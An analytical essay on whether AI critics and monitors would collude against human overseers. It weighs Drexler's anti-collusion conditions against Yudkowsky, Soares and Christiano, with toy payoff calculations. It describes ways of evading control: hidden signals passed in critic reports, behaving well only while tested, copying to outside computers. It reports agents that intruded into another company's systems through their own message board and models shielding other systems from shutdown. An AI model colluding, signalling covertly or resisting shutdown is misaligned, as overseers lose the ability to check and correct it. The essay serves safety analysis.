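Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily prevent collusion among question-answering AI systems, even if each system is superintelligent and none is trustworthy. The argument, which he reprinted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), rests on six conditions that help collusion and six opposite conditions that disrupt it.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
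|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion still works | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information | Information passes only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
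| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows all of this | Systems lack facts they would need to plan together |

Suppose ten AI critics review a dangerous plan, any one of them can expose it, and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If they are copies of one model and always behave alike, the chance is 80%. Drexler's method therefore depends on how much the critics differ, and today's models make many of the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

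Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons, apart from preventing collusion, to create the conditions that disrupt it. Varied proposers and critics produce better answers. A fixed model that keeps no memory between questions gives more stable results, and it also can't return past favours. A model trained for one task often doesn't need general knowledge of its circumstances.

Drexler would also divide large tasks so that no single AI is in charge of a whole task. If a city wanted flood defences, several AI models would propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. People would choose a plan, advised by other AIs that competed to find problems. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while other AIs monitored the work and reported to people, who could revise the plan. He points out that large human organisations already work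 much like this. People keep the most important decision, but they have to understand the proposals and criticism well enough to make it.

Many current AI products don't fit this design, because companies sell agents that work for long periods, remember what they have done and exchange messages with other agents, often copies of the same model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had set up their own message board, so developers have to enforce limits on communication as well as announce them.

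Drexler claims that people can build safe arrangements, and an example of an unsafe one does not refute that. But someone would have to choose the safe ones. Karnofsky guesses that AIs without such limits will eventually be more powerful. If so, a company racing its competitors would have a reason to remove the limits.

### A treasure chest the children cannot guard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AIs capable enough to matter would probably collude. In the book's online supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* describes an imaginary city of sociopaths governed in name by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, which suits the children, who also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest.

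Whether a reward persuades an AI to report a plot depends partly on how likely the other plotters are to stay silent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose twenty AIs could seize resources worth 1,000 and divide them equally, for 50 each. People offer 10 to any AI that reports the plot, and an AI gets nothing if it joins and the plot fails. If the plot has a probability $p$ of success, joining is worth $50p$, which is more than the reward for informing once $p$ is above 20%. Suppose also that the plot succeeds whenever nobody informs. If each AI independently has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that a plotter's nineteen partners all do so is about 38%, and joining is worth more than informing. If each has only a 90% chance, the figure drops to 14%, and informing is worth more.

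A small change in how far the AIs can trust one another therefore reverses the result. Drexler wants to keep that trust low. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be high, and they also expect the reward to lose its value. An AI that informs on others has to believe that people will still control the reward when it is due, much as a noble who fought for a deposed king had to believe the king would have land to give.

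Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be under the most pressure to collude when people are about to gain lasting control, for example by having the AIs work out how to make superintelligent AI reliably serve human interests. They compare this to asking sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. Earlier in the work, an AI with a poor chance of success can wait for a better one. When the work is nearly finished, it has no later chance to wait for, so it will search hardest for a way to collude. Good behaviour in the earlier stages would therefore be weak evidence of how the AIs will behave at the end.

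Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could find suitable monitors. A monitor has to be smart enough to understand every trick the other AIs might use, yet limited enough that people need not worry that it will betray them. If it does catch an AI cheating, people still need to know what to do next. They think adding AIs mostly makes a plan so complicated that nobody can see where it fails.

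This argument applies to AIs that want resources and can plan for a distant future. A system that only answers the question in front of it has no use for a twentieth of the world. In an online exchange in 2022, Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked Drexler what those AIs could do to stop somebody from building stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that they could design and test defences, which people could put in place before stronger systems arrived, so that those systems would find little they could attack. If Yudkowsky is right about the timing, the defences would have to be ready within months.

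### Whether AIs could keep a bargain

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate, examined collusion in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He imagined two AI agents that each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, that agent earns the point and the thief loses 2 points. If they play only once, each does better by stopping the other, so neither steals.

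When the agents play every day, they can leave each other alone. An agent that breaks this truce earns 2 points that day, one for its own cookie and one for stopping its partner, but earns nothing afterwards if the truce ends for good. Keeping the truce earns 1 point a day indefinitely, which is better if the agent values the next day's points more than half as much as today's.

A designer could prevent this by having the agents meet only once, but Christiano lists other ways they might reach the same deal. They could bind themselves to a promise, read each other's reasoning or, in some cases, predict each other by running a simulation. He is not sure his list is complete.

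Christiano still doubted that collusion was inevitable, because of how developers train AI. The usual method compares a model with slightly altered versions of itself and adjusts it towards whichever does best on the current case. A model that lets a thief go to keep a truce scores a point less than a version that stops the theft, and the goodwill it earns doesn't count towards its score. Christiano could cite a theorem for this, but it covers simpler problems than training large neural networks. He accepted that training might produce a model with long-term goals of its own, and he advised against relying on conflict between several such models.

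*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about checks and balances. Developers can keep searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, without having to persuade AIs that competing is in their interest. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires both that AIs are inclined to cooperate with each other and that nothing people can verify and train for would work as a check.

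Christiano's reply is weaker against an AI that knows when it is in training. Such an agent could stop every theft while it was being scored and return to the truce afterwards. Christiano has since warned of this ability. He said in a Toronto lecture that AI systems can notice tests and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution.

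In 2022, Yudkowsky gave an example of a bargain between AIs that people could neither join nor detect. One AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs, and each secretly has its own goal. The first AI's design contains hidden code for a new AI that would divide the universe between the two of them. The second is capable enough to notice the code and approves the design, but the people in charge see only that it passed inspection.

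Christiano answered that the first AIs able to cooperate would probably be too messy for them to read each other's code in this way, so they would have to judge one another mainly by behaviour, as people do. He did not rule out such bargains in the distant future, but thought Yudkowsky expected them too early. Some current models protect other systems from shutdown without any bargain, though they also protect human colleagues.

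AIs may also not need to read code to ally against people. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that AIs with conflicting goals would do so for more ordinary reasons. In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a reader compares people to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers against each other. The powers see through the scheme because they understand each other better than the leader understands either. This worry is reasonable for two rivals, but it applies less well to Drexler's design, in which the systems would be numerous and might not know who the others were.

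### A rule of law without people

Some people hope that AIs with different aims would need property rights to deal safely with one another, and that these rights would also protect people. They reason that an AI that robbed people would look untrustworthy to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*. They argue that a man who takes eggs from his own hens does not get a reputation as a thief, and that AIs could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring everyone else's.

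They also think AIs would have better ways to build trust than courts. AIs might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easy to verify, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI to represent them both. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. A lecture described in the University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that law is useful to people because they can process only so much information, tend to be biased and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

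Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power, though they don't claim to know how or when. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the mice would have at most formal authority.

Comparing people to mice is unfair to people in some ways. Mice did not design humans, cannot understand a contract and would not notice if somebody broke one. Children are a closer match, and many receive their inheritance when they grow up, although their trustees could easily have cheated them. Courts and other adults protect children because enough capable people care about them.

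Law can therefore protect weaker parties if some of the powerful ones want it to. To protect people, it would need at least a few powerful AIs to value human interests. Christiano set much the same condition in 2015 for any design that combines agents with long-term goals. If that condition were met, rival AIs might be useful even if people could not tell which ones were trustworthy, because the trustworthy ones could expose the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if developers can't get one AI to do good work for them, adding more is unlikely to help.

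### Who controls the rewards and the messages

During training, people control the rewards completely, because they own the computers and write the scoring rules. Once an AI is deployed, its developers can still reward it by continuing to use it or punish it by switching it off. These incentives depend on people controlling the computers the AI runs on, so an AI that copied itself to a computer outside their control would escape them.

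Messages may be harder to control. Drexler relies on narrow channels between systems, but people still have to read what passes through them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages. A critic has to pass on some information to be useful, and its report on a design could contain a signal that only another AI would recognise. A developer could allow only very short answers, such as "approve" or "reject", which would leave little room for a signal but would also remove the explanation that a human judge needs.

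AIs could also use rivalry among people in the same way. Gibbs reports that Christiano said in Toronto that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power. Two companies that each believed their own AI's account of the other would be in a similar position. People would have to stay fairly united to keep AIs divided.

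### Whether a small step is small enough to check

Even if the AIs remain opponents, a judge has to decide between them. In the formal results on debate, the judge can be far less capable than the debaters if they can reduce their dispute to one question she can answer. Christiano is optimistic about this, and wrote in his reply to Yudkowsky that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

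A comment on *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* objects that this intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Many tasks that people delegate are harder to check. Someone who buys a large program can see that it runs, but may find it very hard to tell whether it has security holes.

Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct and complete design, people of that time could not have worked out why the air would come out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know. If one expert had said it would cool a room and another that it would set the room on fire, breaking the dispute into smaller parts would not have helped, because each part would have depended on the same unfamiliar physics.

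But they could have built one in an empty field and felt the air. An experiment can settle a dispute that a judge cannot follow, so an honest AI might win by proposing a safe test and predicting the result. This works only if the harm would show up in the test. Christiano points out that some bad actions would have no consequences people could recognise for many years, and by then the world might be too complicated for them to judge the result. An AI that suspected a test could also behave well until it was over.

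A persuasive AI could mislead the judge even on a question she was able to answer. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky expects that AIs capable of decisive feats of engineering would also be so good at manipulating people that debates between the AIs would be pointless. Christiano replies that an AI trained mainly for research, with tools and colleagues suited to research, might well surpass people at research before it surpasses them at manipulation. That could leave a period in which AIs do valuable work and people can still judge their arguments, though nobody knows how long it would last. The critic in Google DeepMind's experiment had already learned to bluff a weak judge.

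### Authority in name only

Suppose two AIs recommend different energy plans for a country, and no official can follow the reasoning behind either. The government adopts the plan from the AI with the better record. A minister makes the decision and Parliament approves it, but the content of the plan comes from the AI. If most important decisions are made this way, people have handed power to AI without deciding to.

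*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a similar concern about proposals for using a variety of AIs to copy the checks and balances of the American constitution. The AIs might restrain one another as planned and still act as an unchecked government towards people. The house owner's surveyor posed the same problem on a small scale.

Refusing advice that nobody understands also has drawbacks. In a 2018 interview, Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up whatever else AI could do for them that they don't understand. A country or company that usually refused would probably fall behind one that usually agreed.

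In November 2026, American AI executives argued about whether people should ever openly hand over such decisions (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of control (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The energy plan would formally satisfy that requirement, since an elected government approved it.

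The best reply is that people already govern while depending on experts they cannot assess. Few voters or ministers can evaluate a central bank's models or the design of a nuclear reactor. The technology executive Adam D'Angelo put a version of this argument to Yudkowsky in an online debate. Courts also mostly work, even though prosecutors and defence lawyers have every opportunity to collude, since they share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client.

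People who can't follow experts' reasoning can still control them by setting aims, watching results and replacing those who fail. A voter who knows nothing about interest rates can notice that prices have doubled. Savers do something similar when they choose a voting policy for their shares.

Yudkowsky replied to D'Angelo that all the lawyers together could not overpower everyone else. Human experts also need the rest of society. Lawyers eat food that other people grow, and a general who wants to defy the president needs soldiers who will follow him. AIs that ran the farms, the power stations and the weapons would need far less cooperation from people. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which AIs "call the shots" and even Donald Trump could not stop them. Under this definition, an elected president could still hold office after a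 takeover.

The comparison with human experts therefore holds only while people can refuse without serious harm. Aghion and Tirole's $c$, the loss to a principal from reversing an agent's decision, helps explain why. If a government could switch off its AI advisers and merely work more slowly, $c$ would be low, and the government would have real authority even if it nearly always took their advice. If switching them off would also shut down the hospitals and the electricity grid, the government's right to switch them off would restrain them very little. A rival AI that could take over the work would make the first one easier to dismiss, but the government would then depend on the rival. To be able to dismiss both, it would need enough trained people and simpler machines to keep essential services running.
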